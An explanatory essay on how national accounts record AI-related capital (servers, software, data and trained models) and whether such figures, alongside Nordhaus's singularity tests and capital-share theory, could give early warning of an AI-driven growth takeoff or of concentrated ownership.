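# Tracking AI capital in official statistics as an early warning

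## How national accounts record capital, and why AI capital might give a warning

National accounts are the official record of a country's output, income, spending and wealth. Statistical offices compile them under shared international rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA), whose latest version dates from 2025. Their best-known figure is gross domestic product (GDP). The standard accounts have no separate line for artificial intelligence. The chips, buildings, software and trained models behind it are included, but grouped with office blocks, laptops and payroll programs.

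Several economists want national accounts to show AI capital separately, and the resulting figures could serve as an early warning. Companies must buy or build AI capital before it can transform an economy, so a good measure of it might change before output, wages or tax receipts do.

### Three routes to GDP

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the American accounts. In BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of its handbook, GDP is the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can get there by three routes:

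- Production: add up every producer's output, less its intermediate inputs.
- Spending: consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.
- Income: employees' pay + taxes on production and imports, less subsidies + net operating surplus (roughly, profit) + depreciation.

An intermediate input is a good or service, such as electricity, that a producer uses up within the period. Value added is output minus intermediate inputs.

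Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, work through a simple example for BEA. A telecommunications company pays a software firm $100 for an AI-enabled customer-service program. The software firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs to make it. On the production route, the software firm adds $80 of value and its suppliers add $20. On the spending route, the only final purchase is the $100 program. On the income route, employees receive $60 and the remaining $40 is operating surplus, before depreciation. Each route totals $100. The income route also gives the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which is 40 percent in this example.

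In practice the routes never give exactly the same total, because statisticians estimate them from different data. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent on the usual measure and 4.4 percent on the income side. Both figures are real, meaning that BEA has removed price changes using price indexes called deflators. In nominal terms, at the prices people actually paid, GDP grew by 6.2 percent. For most goods the difference between real and nominal growth reflects inflation, but for computing it also depends heavily on improvements in performance. If this year's server costs the same as last year's and does twice the work, buying one adds the same amount to nominal investment but twice as much to real investment, provided the deflator captures the improvement.

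### What counts as capital

The $100 program counts as investment because the telecommunications company will go on using it. BEA defines a fixed asset as something produced that is used repeatedly or continuously in production for more than one year. Physical durability doesn't matter. The draft of the 2025 SNA in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024) gives the example of coal, which can be stored for a long time but isn't a fixed asset because it can be burned only once.

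The one-year cutoff divides AI spending in ways a buyer might find odd. In another case from Highfill and colleagues, a software firm pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator, uses it to write a custom program, and sells the program for $100. The program counts as investment, but the licence is an intermediate input, so its $25 is subtracted from the software firm's output to get the firm's value added. GDP is $100, of which $25 is value added at the AI company and $75 at the software firm.

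Fixed assets can be tangible, such as buildings, machinery and computers, or intangible. The intangible ones are called intellectual property products, which include software, databases, research and development (R&D) and artistic originals. BEA has treated software as a fixed asset since 1999 and R&D since 2013, so a long series on intangible capital reflects changes in the rules as well as changes in what companies do.

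Investment is a flow, so much per quarter or per year. The capital stock is what has piled up. Leaving price changes aside,

stock at year's end = stock at year's start + investment − depreciation,

where depreciation covers wear, normal obsolescence and ordinary accidents. A company that buys $10 billion of servers a year and loses $10 billion of value to obsolescence has enormous investment and a flat stock. GDP, being gross, takes nothing off for that loss. The UK Statistics Authority draft concedes that value added ought to be net, since depreciation is a cost of production, and puts the gross habit down to the difficulty of measuring depreciation and to long tradition. The habit does little harm with bridges. With chips that age in a few years, gross figures can look a good deal healthier than what remains after replacement.

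National accounts also don't count capital gains as income, because nothing is produced when an asset rises in price. If an AI company's share price doubles, its owners are richer, but their measured income doesn't change. Much of the wealth that people associate with AI is therefore outside both GDP and measured income.

The accounts also sort everyone into institutional sectors: companies, government, households, the rest of the world and a small category for nonprofits. Statisticians can record the same purchase differently depending on the buyer's sector. A graphics card is private investment if a company buys it for its business, government investment if a ministry buys it, and consumption if a household buys it, even if all three run the same model on it.

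National accounts also distinguish where capital is located from who owns it. GDP covers production inside a country's borders, whoever owns the plant, while national income covers what residents earn by supplying labour and property. BEA illustrates this with car factories, but the same applies to data centres. If a US company owns a data centre in Ireland, its output counts towards Irish GDP and the company's profit towards US national income. When the legal owner and the user differ, as they often do with leases, the SNA assigns the asset to the "economic owner", the party that takes the risks and claims the benefits of using it. A table for the company sector adds all companies together, so it doesn't show which firms own the servers, or whether there are three owners or three thousand.

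### What AI capital consists of

AI capital means the lasting assets that companies and governments use to develop and run AI: chips, servers, data centres, software, data and trained models. The US accounts record servers and the chips inside them as computer equipment, data-centre buildings as structures, and software and research as intellectual property products. How far the accounts capture data and trained models depends on rules that are still changing.

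The national accounts have no total for AI capital. Highfill and colleagues write that they "do not view AI itself as an asset type", although the pursuit of AI leads companies to invest in many assets. Even at BEA's finest level of detail, the supply and use tables, which show what each industry makes and buys, do not separate out AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables' thousands of product categories include three for different types of powered circular saw blade but none for AI alone.

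Other countries are no further along. According to the OECD's *Investment* chapter, no standard definition of AI investment exists yet. The 2025 SNA names AI systems as a kind of software, but the OECD does not expect data on the new basis from enough countries before about 2030. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still uses the 2008 rules, which do not explicitly mention AI. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out a plan for a separate AI account. In the United States, BEA (2026) announced in June that it would publish experimental statistics on the size of the US AI economy before the end of the year. In August, BEA's *Digital Economy* web page listed several research papers on AI but no AI account. The announcement describes a measure of production, not of the capital stock or who owns it.

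### Where each payment lands

This example has a chip maker, a data-centre owner, an AI developer and an insurer, all in one country. It uses invented numbers and leaves out electricity and any other inputs not mentioned here. The developer pays 60 to rent computing. It spends 20 of that on training, which builds a new model, and 40 on inference, which runs the finished model to answer customers. It also pays 10 in salaries to the staff who train the model.

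| Transaction | Amount | How statisticians record it | Adds to GDP by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner buys servers from chip maker | 100 | Investment in equipment | 100 |
| AI developer rents computing from data centre | 60 | Intermediate input | 0 |
| AI developer keeps the model it has trained | 30 (no sale) | Investment in intellectual property, valued at cost | 30 |
| Insurer subscribes to the AI service | 70 | Intermediate input | 0 |
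| Households buy insurance | 200 | Consumption | 200 |

GDP is 330. The production approach gives the same total, with value added of 100 at the chip maker, 60 at the data centre, 40 at the developer (70 in subscriptions plus a model worth 30, minus 60 in rent) and 130 at the insurer.

The payments of 60 and 70, which a business newspaper would call AI revenue, both net out. The price of the insurance already includes the 70. Of the 60, the 20 spent on training is recorded as part of the model's value. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) likewise classes computing for model training as investment, provided the company books it as R&D. If the company books it as a running expense, the asset can go unrecorded.

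Whether spending on AI computing adds directly to GDP depends on the buyer. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy list the cases in which it does: a consumer's own ChatGPT subscription (consumption), the Department of Defense running its models on Microsoft's cloud (government spending), and a foreign firm renting Google's computers in the United States (exports). A company that buys ChatGPT for its staff adds nothing directly, because the software is an input to its business. They know of no data on how computing divides between final buyers and businesses that use it as an input.

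Now suppose the insurer pays for its subscription by dismissing staff who cost it 70, and sells the same 200 of insurance as before. The insurance still contributes 200 to GDP, but income that used to be wages at the insurer now goes to the AI developer and its suppliers. A government watching only total GDP would not see this change, and many such transactions would shift a considerable amount of income from labour to capital.

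Suppose instead that the servers come from abroad. Investment is still 100, but statisticians subtract 100 of imports, so GDP is 230 instead of 330. The country has the same machines either way. This is a good reason to look at the capital itself, not its contribution to GDP, when estimating how much AI a country can run.

### The warning that capital might give

The idea of using investment data to track new technologies is older than the AI boom. In an earlier handbook chapter, BEA calls private fixed investment a barometer of confidence in future growth and suggests using its composition to assess how far a new technology has spread. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has called for national accounts and supplementary "satellite" accounts to identify AI-related capital separately.

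The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) makes the most urgent case for measuring AI. PIIE (2026) estimates that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of nominal GDP in 2025, under 1 percent of the national total, while its quality-adjusted output grew at roughly 2,600 percent a year. PIIE wants statistical agencies to develop the measures now, while the sector is small in money terms, in case policymakers badly need them during a later "phase change".

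So far, the order of events fits the idea that AI capital could give an early warning. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that investment in data centres had risen sharply by mid-2026, while effects on the labour market were small and mixed and effects on productivity were small. Carpinelli and colleagues also observe that AI appears in the accounts first as spending, and that productivity gains follow more slowly. But investment would also have risen first if the boom were a mistake, because companies invest based on what they expect to earn. At this stage, a surge in data centres looks much the same whether or not the expected customers arrive.

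The warning time may also be short. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a high-end rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including land and buildings, and about $0.2 million a year to run, and that it rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully rented rack would pay for itself within about a year. On those figures, output from new AI capital could follow the investment by months, and the statistics also take months to compile. Changes in how other industries organise their work would be slower, so the statistics could give more warning of them.

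Data on AI capital might warn of two developments. One is takeoff, a lasting, AI-driven acceleration of economic growth or of AI progress itself. The other is concentration, in which a small number of firms, people or countries own or control most AI capital or the income from it. Either could happen without the other, and they call for different evidence. The natural evidence for takeoff is the quantity of capital and how fast it grows, in real terms. Detecting concentration requires knowing who owns the servers and models, and who has the right to use them.

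To be useful, any such warning must meet three conditions. It must come early enough for a government to respond; if a new tax takes two years to draft, pass and collect, six months' notice is of little help. It must be right often enough, counting false alarms as well as misses, because a government that restricts or taxes an industry over an ordinary investment boom does real damage and will be slower to believe the next alarm. And someone must be able to act on it. A small country whose businesses run on foreign-owned data centres might get early and accurate notice that three companies abroad control nearly all the computing it depends on, but have no regulator with authority over any of them.

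## Choosing the signal: what takeoff and concentration would look like in the accounts

A takeoff would eventually affect almost every series in the national accounts, but most of those series also move for ordinary reasons. Growth theory helps narrow down which series to watch. Much depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

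### What substitution does to the capital share

Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines. Firms respond by using more machines per worker, and the elasticity of substitution, *s*, is the percentage by which they raise that ratio. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes if *s* is above one, in which case spending on machines rises relative to the wage bill, and gross complements if *s* is below one, in which case it falls. If *s* is exactly one, the "Cobb-Douglas" case, the shares of income going to capital and labour don't change.

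The same number determines what happens when capital becomes abundant. If *s* is constant and competition pays each input according to what it adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((*s* − 1)/*s*).

"Effective" means adjusted for quality. The exponent combines two opposing effects. More machines earn income, but each one earns less relative to a worker, because machines are no longer scarce.

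The same rise in effective capital per worker can raise or lower the capital share, depending on *s*. In an economy with a capital share of 40 percent, capital income is 0.67 times labour income. If effective capital per worker rises tenfold and *s* is 1.25, what a unit of capital earns relative to a worker falls by a factor of about 6.3. There are ten times as many units per worker, so the income ratio rises by a factor of about 1.6, to 1.06, and the capital share reaches about 51 percent. If *s* is 0.8, a unit's relative earnings fall by a factor of about 18, so the income ratio drops to 0.37 and the capital share to about 27 percent.

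How far *s* exceeds one also matters. For the capital share to rise from 40 to 80 percent, effective capital per worker must rise about 7,800-fold if *s* is 1.25, but only 36-fold if *s* is 2.

Most estimates for the economy so far put *s* at or below one, which means that returns to capital fall fast enough as wealth accumulates to keep capital's share of income from rising. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* gives this as the reason many economists rejected Thomas Piketty's argument that accumulating wealth would keep raising that share. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth.

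The capital share matters for growth because an economy can use its output to build more capital, but not more workers. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, which includes a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by (1 − the capital share). With technical progress of 1 percent a year, a capital share of 33 percent gives growth of about 1.5 percent. If automation leaves 5 percent of income to land and nearly all the rest to capital, growth is 20 percent.

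### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, turned this theory into a set of tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asked whether advances in computing were about to lift economic growth sharply. He revised the working paper in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year, so that he could put dates on his results.

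His model makes five main assumptions:

- The economy produces one good, which people can consume or turn into capital.
- The two inputs are "information capital" and labour, and labour grows slowly or not at all.
- People save and invest a constant share of output.
- All technical progress makes capital more productive, at a constant rate.
- The elasticity of substitution is above one.

Growth then follows from an accounting rule:

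output growth = capital share × (growth in capital's productivity + growth in capital) + labour share × growth in labour.

As effective capital outgrows labour, the capital share rises towards 100 percent and slow growth in labour stops limiting output. Output is reinvested in capital that becomes more productive every year, so growth accelerates even though technical progress does not. If *s* is below one, the capital share and growth in output per person both fall towards zero, however fast computers improve.

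Nordhaus simulated the model with constant labour, capital productivity rising 10 percent a year, and *s* at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year around when the capital share passed 80 percent. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, while labour's share of income dwindled.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which the economy generates the data that improves its capital, so capital's productivity doesn't rise at a rate set from outside. With capital accumulation, output can become unbounded in finite time, without Nordhaus's assumption that capital and labour are gross substitutes. An elasticity of substitution below one in the official data would therefore not rule out a takeoff.

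### The six tests

Nordhaus compared his model's predictions with US data, mainly from BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table uses the six tests in his revised paper, Nordhaus (2017). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the same six from the published article.

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | 1.08 or 0.66 for non-farm business in 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
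| Rising productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Rising capital share | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed, but about 100 years from the singularity |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-to-output ratio | Down by 0.2 percent a year in 2000–2012, after faster falls | Failed |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Intellectual property products up from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012; information-processing equipment down from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent | Passed, but more than 100 years from the singularity |
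| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Failed |

The productivity measure here is total factor productivity, the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain.

Nordhaus estimated the elasticity at 1.08 when he assumed that technical progress had favoured capital and labour equally, and at 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them, using the same data both times. Neither assumption is obviously right, and the published estimates he reviewed also fell on both sides of one. The elasticity is central to the theory, but it is nearly useless as an early warning because even a better estimate would rest on decades of data.

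The sixth test checks whether official statistics miss much of the progress in computing. Suppose statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved. The airline would then appear to produce more with the same inputs, so its measured productivity would rise. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries and found that only the computer and electronics industry itself stood out, with productivity growing by 8 percent a year.

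The six tests in the 2015 version did not include this one or the elasticity test. It tested instead whether the price of capital goods relative to wages was falling at an increasing rate, and whether wage growth was accelerating. Both tests failed, because the relative price of capital fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s but only 0.5 percent a year in 2000–2012, while growth in real pay slowed from 2.0 to 1.1 percent.

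Nordhaus also examined demand. Rapid progress in one industry could raise overall growth if consumers shifted their spending towards its products. In BEA's consumption data going back to 1929, the categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to shrink slightly as a share of spending. He estimated the resulting drag on consumption growth at around 0.1 percent a year.

Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". For the two tests that passed, he extended the trends to estimate when it might arrive. If the capital share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He called such projections primitive, but he meant the tests for continuing use. The introduction to the published article, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes them as able to give "early warning signs".

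In 2015 Nordhaus noted that the capital share and the share of information capital use nominal values, so errors in price indexes hardly affect them. Only the tests based on these shares passed. The others depended more on deflators, although he argued that measurement errors were too small to explain the results.

### What the tests could miss

Critics have objected to both the model and the use of past trends. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the data contradicted four of the six original predictions and calls for a singularity model that fits better. A commenter on the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that Nordhaus relied on "a relatively small amount of pretty short-term data" and strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* summarises a report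 in which Tom Davidson takes Nordhaus's indicators mostly as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2050, but does not rule it out later.

A deeper problem with the trend projections is that they assume the future economy will resemble the one that produced the data, whereas a takeoff might begin when that stops being true. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can build robots that do a worker's job, but at first the robots cost too much. As the economy grows, wages rise and the robots eventually become worth building. Until then the capital share stays constant, and afterwards it climbs towards 100 percent. If the share starts at 40 percent, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds two-thirds of the cost of a robot that can replace one worker. A government watching only income shares would see nothing unusual until that had happened. Comparing the cost of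 AI labour with human wages would give it a better chance of seeing the change coming.

The capital share can also mislead because it can rise even when *s* is below one, since AI can transfer whole tasks from workers to machines. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by an institute at the AI company Anthropic, sets the elasticity of substitution *between tasks* at 0.5. In its extreme scenario, labour's share of income still falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario.

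In the opposite case, growth takes off while the capital share stays constant. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes labour, combined with capital in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Consumption grows fast, and labour keeps a constant share of the income from producing it. They call this an edge case, but it is still a reason to look inside the industries that make capital goods, because electronics could become almost fully automated while the national capital share barely changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore tracks how much of each dollar spent on electronics becomes capital income, including capital income earned throughout the supply chain.

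Automation might also spread widely without accelerating growth much. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest ones limit total output. In their model, growth accelerates very slowly, even after machines have taken over most tasks. In that case, a rise in AI capital would correctly indicate automation, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of imminent takeoff.

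### Should the capital-to-output ratio rise or fall?

Nordhaus expected the capital-to-output ratio to rise at an accelerating rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab left the ratio out of its tracker, arguing that it could move in either direction. Companies might accumulate a lot of AI capital before automation is widespread enough to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

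Trammell and Korinek's simplest model illustrates the later phase. If machines can do all work, output is roughly *A* × capital, where *A* is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. The capital-to-output ratio is then 1/*A*. If *A* is 0.5, the capital stock equals two years of output. If better technology raises *A* to 2, the capital stock equals six months of output, and the economy grows much faster.

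Part of the disagreement is about units. Nordhaus measured capital "in efficiency units", which count every improvement in quality as more capital. In his model, the ratio of capital to output then rises towards a ceiling. If the same capital is measured by the output people gave up to build it, the ratio eventually falls. So whether an official ratio rises or falls in a takeoff could depend on how fully statisticians have adjusted for quality.

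The ratio is still informative alongside output growth. If it rises while growth stays flat, companies are building capacity that has not yet raised output and may never do so. If it falls while growth accelerates, existing capital is producing more, which is much stronger evidence of takeoff.

Economists also disagree about interest rates. Nordhaus wrote that the return on capital and real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. Trammell and Korinek conclude that they would rise, because the interest rate must match what a machine can earn. The equations in Nordhaus's model support their conclusion, because the return on capital goes up if each unit produces more every year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that people who expect to be much richer will save only if they receive a high return. Real interest rates might therefore rise before growth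 does, although heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

Wages are a poor signal because theory doesn't establish whether they would rise or fall. They soar in Nordhaus's simulation, but in Trammell and Korinek's models they can also stagnate or fall, for instance when firms move capital from equipping workers to building robots.

### Why ownership needs its own series

None of these series can show concentration. Suppose the capital share rises from 40 to 51 percent in a country of 100 households with equal wages. If the households own equal amounts of capital, each receives 1 percent of national income before and after. If one household owns half the capital, its share of national income rises from about 21 to 26 percent. The national accounts would show the same rise in the capital share in both cases.

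Nordhaus recognised this limit. As long as people own companies, directly or through institutions such as governments, capital income eventually reaches people. He wrote that who receives it depends on politics, taxes, benefits and inheritance.

Household ownership is also different from control. Three companies might run nearly all of a country's AI servers while millions of savers held their shares through pension funds and received the income. Detecting concentration therefore requires at least two series, one for the firms that control AI capital and one for the people who receive its income. Either could change while the capital share stayed flat, for example if one cloud company bought another.

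Concentration could also feed back into growth. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than people who live mainly on capital. A shift of income towards owners could therefore raise saving and speed up capital accumulation.

### The likely order of signals

Investment should move first, but no country has been through an AI takeoff, so the expected order of the other signals comes from models and from the early stages of the present boom. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the supply of capital adjusts slowly, so returns to its owners rise in the first years, and almost all the divergence between the model's scenarios comes after 2027. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks direct economic effects instead of more speculative leading indicators, so its tracker is better suited to confirming a takeoff than to predicting one.

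| Candidate signal | Expected direction | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Real investment in AI capital, and the resulting stock | Up | First |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Up | Early, during the build-out |
| Real interest rates | Up | Early if investors anticipate takeoff; otherwise as returns rise |
| Capital-to-output ratio | Up, then down | Rises during the build-out; falls once machines produce with little labour |
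| Capital share of income | Up | As machines take over tasks; possibly late and sudden |
| Productivity and output growth | Up | Last, as confirmation |
| Share of AI capital that the largest firms control | Up if control is concentrating | At any stage, even without takeoff |
| Share of capital income that the top households receive | Up if income is concentrating | At any stage; matters more as the capital share rises |

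## Counting software, data and trained models as investment

Investment in AI capital should rise before the other signs of a takeoff, but the national accounts will show this rise only where statisticians classify the spending as investment. The international rules for classifying spending on software, data and trained models have changed repeatedly since 1993, and most national figures do not yet reflect the latest changes.

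### How the rules came to include data and AI

The 1993 SNA treated software as an asset. The 2008 version added research and development and widened the software category to include databases, as van de Ven (2022) outlines in a course on national accounts. The United States adopted each set of changes five or six years later. The 2025 SNA adds data as an asset and gives AI its own line within software. The United Nations wants countries to make these changes in 2029–2030, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026), a BEA paper on measuring data. Until then, a warning system that includes data will have to rely on experimental estimates.

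Counting data as investment removes an inconsistency in the 2008 rules. Suppose a company spends $80 collecting data and $20 arranging it in a database. If it sells the database for $100, statisticians count the full $100 as the buyer's investment. If it keeps the database for its own use, they count only the $20. *Recording of data in the National Accounts* (2023), by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, explains that the 2008 rules implicitly treated the information itself as something nobody had produced. The group, which brings together the international organisations that maintain the SNA, proposed counting the cost of collection as well.

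The United Nations' *Digitalisation* chapter, a late draft of the new rules, defines data as information content produced by observing phenomena and recording, organising and storing the results in digital form. The information must also bring an economic benefit when used in production. Payroll records that a company creates only to pay its staff don't qualify, but Santiago Calderón notes that they can if the company deliberately keeps them to design better pay packages.

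The definition excludes the "observable phenomena" themselves. A shopper hesitating over a pair of shoes is an observable phenomenon, and the retailer's digital record of it is data. The shopper produces nothing by agreeing to be tracked, and the retailer is the first owner of the record. If the retailer pays for permission to track her, the payment is a kind of rent and adds to the cost of the data. By the same logic, a developer that trains a model on free text from the web would record the cost of downloading, filtering and storing the text, however much work went into writing it.

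Data also has to be used for more than a year to count as a fixed asset. Much of it isn't, including the browsing records that advertisers use to target people. In 2023 the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommended counting all data that companies make for themselves as investment, because statisticians can rarely separate the short-lived part. Under the later draft, they should treat clearly short-lived data as an intermediate input where they can. Where they can't, they may keep the combined total and assume a short average life. Some spending on data that is useless within a year will therefore still count as investment and raise GDP.

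AI systems go into a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The draft encourages but doesn't require countries to publish an "of which" item for AI, a figure for the part of the class that is AI. When the UN Statistics Division consulted on the idea, some respondents doubted that they could tell AI software from other software. Many countries may therefore adopt the new rules without publishing a figure for AI.

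National accounts count a machine with AI built in as a machine. The working group's endorsed guidance on AI, *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, gives the example of a farmer who buys a self-driving tractor. The farmer's investment is a tractor, and the AI asset belongs to the firm that made the software. A country could therefore fill its farms and factories with such machines while the AI line in its own accounts stayed close to zero.

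### How AI software enters the supply and use tables

BEA's illustrations show that how software is recorded depends on who makes it and how the user pays for it. Supply tables list what each industry makes, and use tables list who buys it. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company buys a $100 AI program from a software firm. The supply table records the program as output of the software industry, and the use table records it as investment.

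In another example, the telecommunications company makes the program itself, spending $50 on research to develop the AI and then $50 on building the customer-service application. Neither is for sale, but the supply table now shows the telecommunications industry as the maker of $50 of research and $50 of software, and the use table shows $100 of investment. A statistician would miss all of this investment by looking only at the software industry, and would miss the $50 of research by looking only at the software category.

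A three-month licence for a code generator counts as an intermediate input, but under the United Nations draft, a software licence that lasts more than a year is an asset of the user. For practical reasons, the draft treats a one-year licence that renews automatically the same way. Computing and software that a company rents by the hour or by the request are services. If businesses moved from long licences to pay-as-you-go AI, their recorded investment would fall even if they used more AI than before.

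The in-house program example also has an awkward consequence for the capital share, because Highfill and colleagues enter the full $100 as operating surplus, which counts as capital income. For example, a company might have sales of 300 and no costs except a wage bill of 200, of which 100 goes to staff who build software for its own use.

- If statisticians treat the software as an expense, value added is 300, the surplus is 100 and the capital share is 33 percent.
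- If they treat it as investment, value added is 400, the surplus is 200 and the capital share is 50 percent.

The company has the same staff, sales and cash in both cases. When countries start counting data as investment around 2030, their measured capital shares will rise for the same reason. Statisticians can keep this from looking like sudden automation by also revising earlier years. BEA's experimental data series goes back to 1997.

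### Recording a $1 billion training run

A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion on training a model: $600 million on rented computing, $250 million on staff and $150 million on data. It buys the computing from a cloud company and the data work, such as labelling images, from contractors. All are in the same country, and the developer will use both the model and the data for several years. The example leaves out the profit margin that statisticians may add to costs when they value an asset a company makes for itself.

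| How statisticians treat the run ($ million) | Software | Research | Data | Added to investment and GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-account software, with data separate | 850 | 0 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Research | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Current expense | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error: data counted in the software as well | 1,000 | 0 | 150 | 1,150 |
| Error: staff counted as both software and research | 850 | 250 | 150 | 1,250 |

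If the run counts as a current expense, it adds nothing to GDP. The cloud company and the contractors, together with their own suppliers, add $750 million of value, but the developer uses up $750 million of inputs and produces no output that the accounts recognise. Measured by income, the total is also zero, because the developer's $1 billion loss cancels out the income of its staff and suppliers.

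Total investment is the same whether AI development is classed as software or as research, but the category it appears in changes. The United Nations draft classes AI systems as software, while Highfill and colleagues record the development of AI as research and only the finished application as software. Santiago Calderón's method also leaves data used for research in the research category, which is why the data column is empty in the table's second row. The new AI line is part of software, so it would show $850 million if the development is classed as software and nothing if it is classed as research. A government looking for a surge in model building should watch software, research and data together.

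The international guidance on how to classify training data has changed. The working group's guidance on AI excluded the cost of training datasets from the value of AI that a company makes for itself, to avoid counting the data twice. The group acknowledged that this would make such a model look cheaper than an identical one that a developer sold, since the selling price would have to cover the data. In the consultation, ten respondents disagreed with the exclusion. The later draft generally keeps data separate, but a developer may include the cost of a database in the value of an AI program if it assembled the database solely to produce that program and can't reuse it. In the example, this exception would move $150 million from data to software and leave the total unchanged.

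The same computing can also be counted as investment twice, even when the accounts are correct. Suppose the cloud company spent $600 million on servers and wore them out on this one training run. Leaving aside electricity and profit, the accounts would show $600 million of investment in servers and then $1 billion of investment in the model and its data, including $600 million for the use of those servers. GDP counts both because it doesn't subtract depreciation. Investment adds up to $1.6 billion, but once the servers are worthless, the capital stock is $1 billion. Adding spending on chips to spending on models to get "AI investment" therefore overstates how much capital companies have accumulated.

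How rented servers are recorded also depends on the contract. If the developer has a long-term contract for dedicated servers and bears the risk of operating them, the draft treats the developer as their economic owner. The servers then appear on the developer's balance sheet, and its payments count mostly as loan repayments. Developers often keep such contracts confidential, so statisticians may not know which treatment applies.

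Finally, a statistical office may not know that the developer spent $1 billion. For software and data that companies make for themselves, BEA starts from the pay of the relevant staff and multiplies it by a factor that covers all other costs, based on the average cost structure of computing industries. If the factor were 2, staff costs of $250 million would give an estimate of $500 million, half of what the developer spent. The method suits a bank whose programmers write its payroll system, but model training needs far more computing per employee. BEA bases its research figures mainly on surveys of what companies report spending, which could capture the computing if respondents included it. The survey of business research first included questions about AI in 2019, when 2,590 American companies reported AI research spending, but Highfill and colleagues found that later surveys hadn't included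 such questions consistently.

### What valuation at cost misses

Under the SNA, statisticians should value software that a company makes for itself at the price it would fetch, or at cost if they can't estimate a price. Few developers sell a frontier model outright, so statisticians usually have to use cost. If two models each cost $1 billion to build, both enter the accounts at $1 billion, even if one goes on to earn $10 billion and the other attracts no customers. The successful model's extra value appears later, as operating surplus when customers pay for it. The figures on model capital would therefore give no early sign that one developer was far ahead of its rivals.

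Valuation at cost also counts a saving as a fall in investment. If a better training method let the developer build an equally capable model for $100 million, nominal investment would drop by 90 percent. A price index could in principle correct this, but only if statisticians measured how much cheaper a given capability had become. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) acknowledges that the cost-based value of companies' data investment goes down if they use AI to automate data work. In a takeoff, AI would do more of the work of building AI, so this error would grow when accurate figures mattered most.

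The one-year rule creates a similar problem. If a developer releases a model in January and replaces it in October, the model isn't a fixed asset under a strict reading, and the cost of training it shouldn't count as investment. Statisticians can't know how long a model will last while the developer is spending the money, so they have to assume a service life. Some of the spending will outlast the model, since the developer can train the successor on the same data. Under the draft, the cost of updating or adding to a dataset also counts as investment. Still, a strict reading would perversely reduce recorded investment when progress sped up, because developers would replace models sooner.

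Businesses that use AI also spend a good deal on adapting it. A law firm might pay two engineers to fine-tune a model (train it further) for a narrower task such as reviewing leases. If the firm expects to use the fine-tuned model for more than a year, the model meets the general test for software investment. But the firm may record much of the cost as an expense in its books. Kruger (2026), writing for the advisory firm EisnerAmper, notes that under American accounting rules companies generally expense data they generate themselves but can capitalise purchased data that has an alternative future use. The working group warns that businesses often report their spending to statisticians using these accounting categories. Estimates based on payrolls avoid this problem, but only for the occupations that statisticians include.

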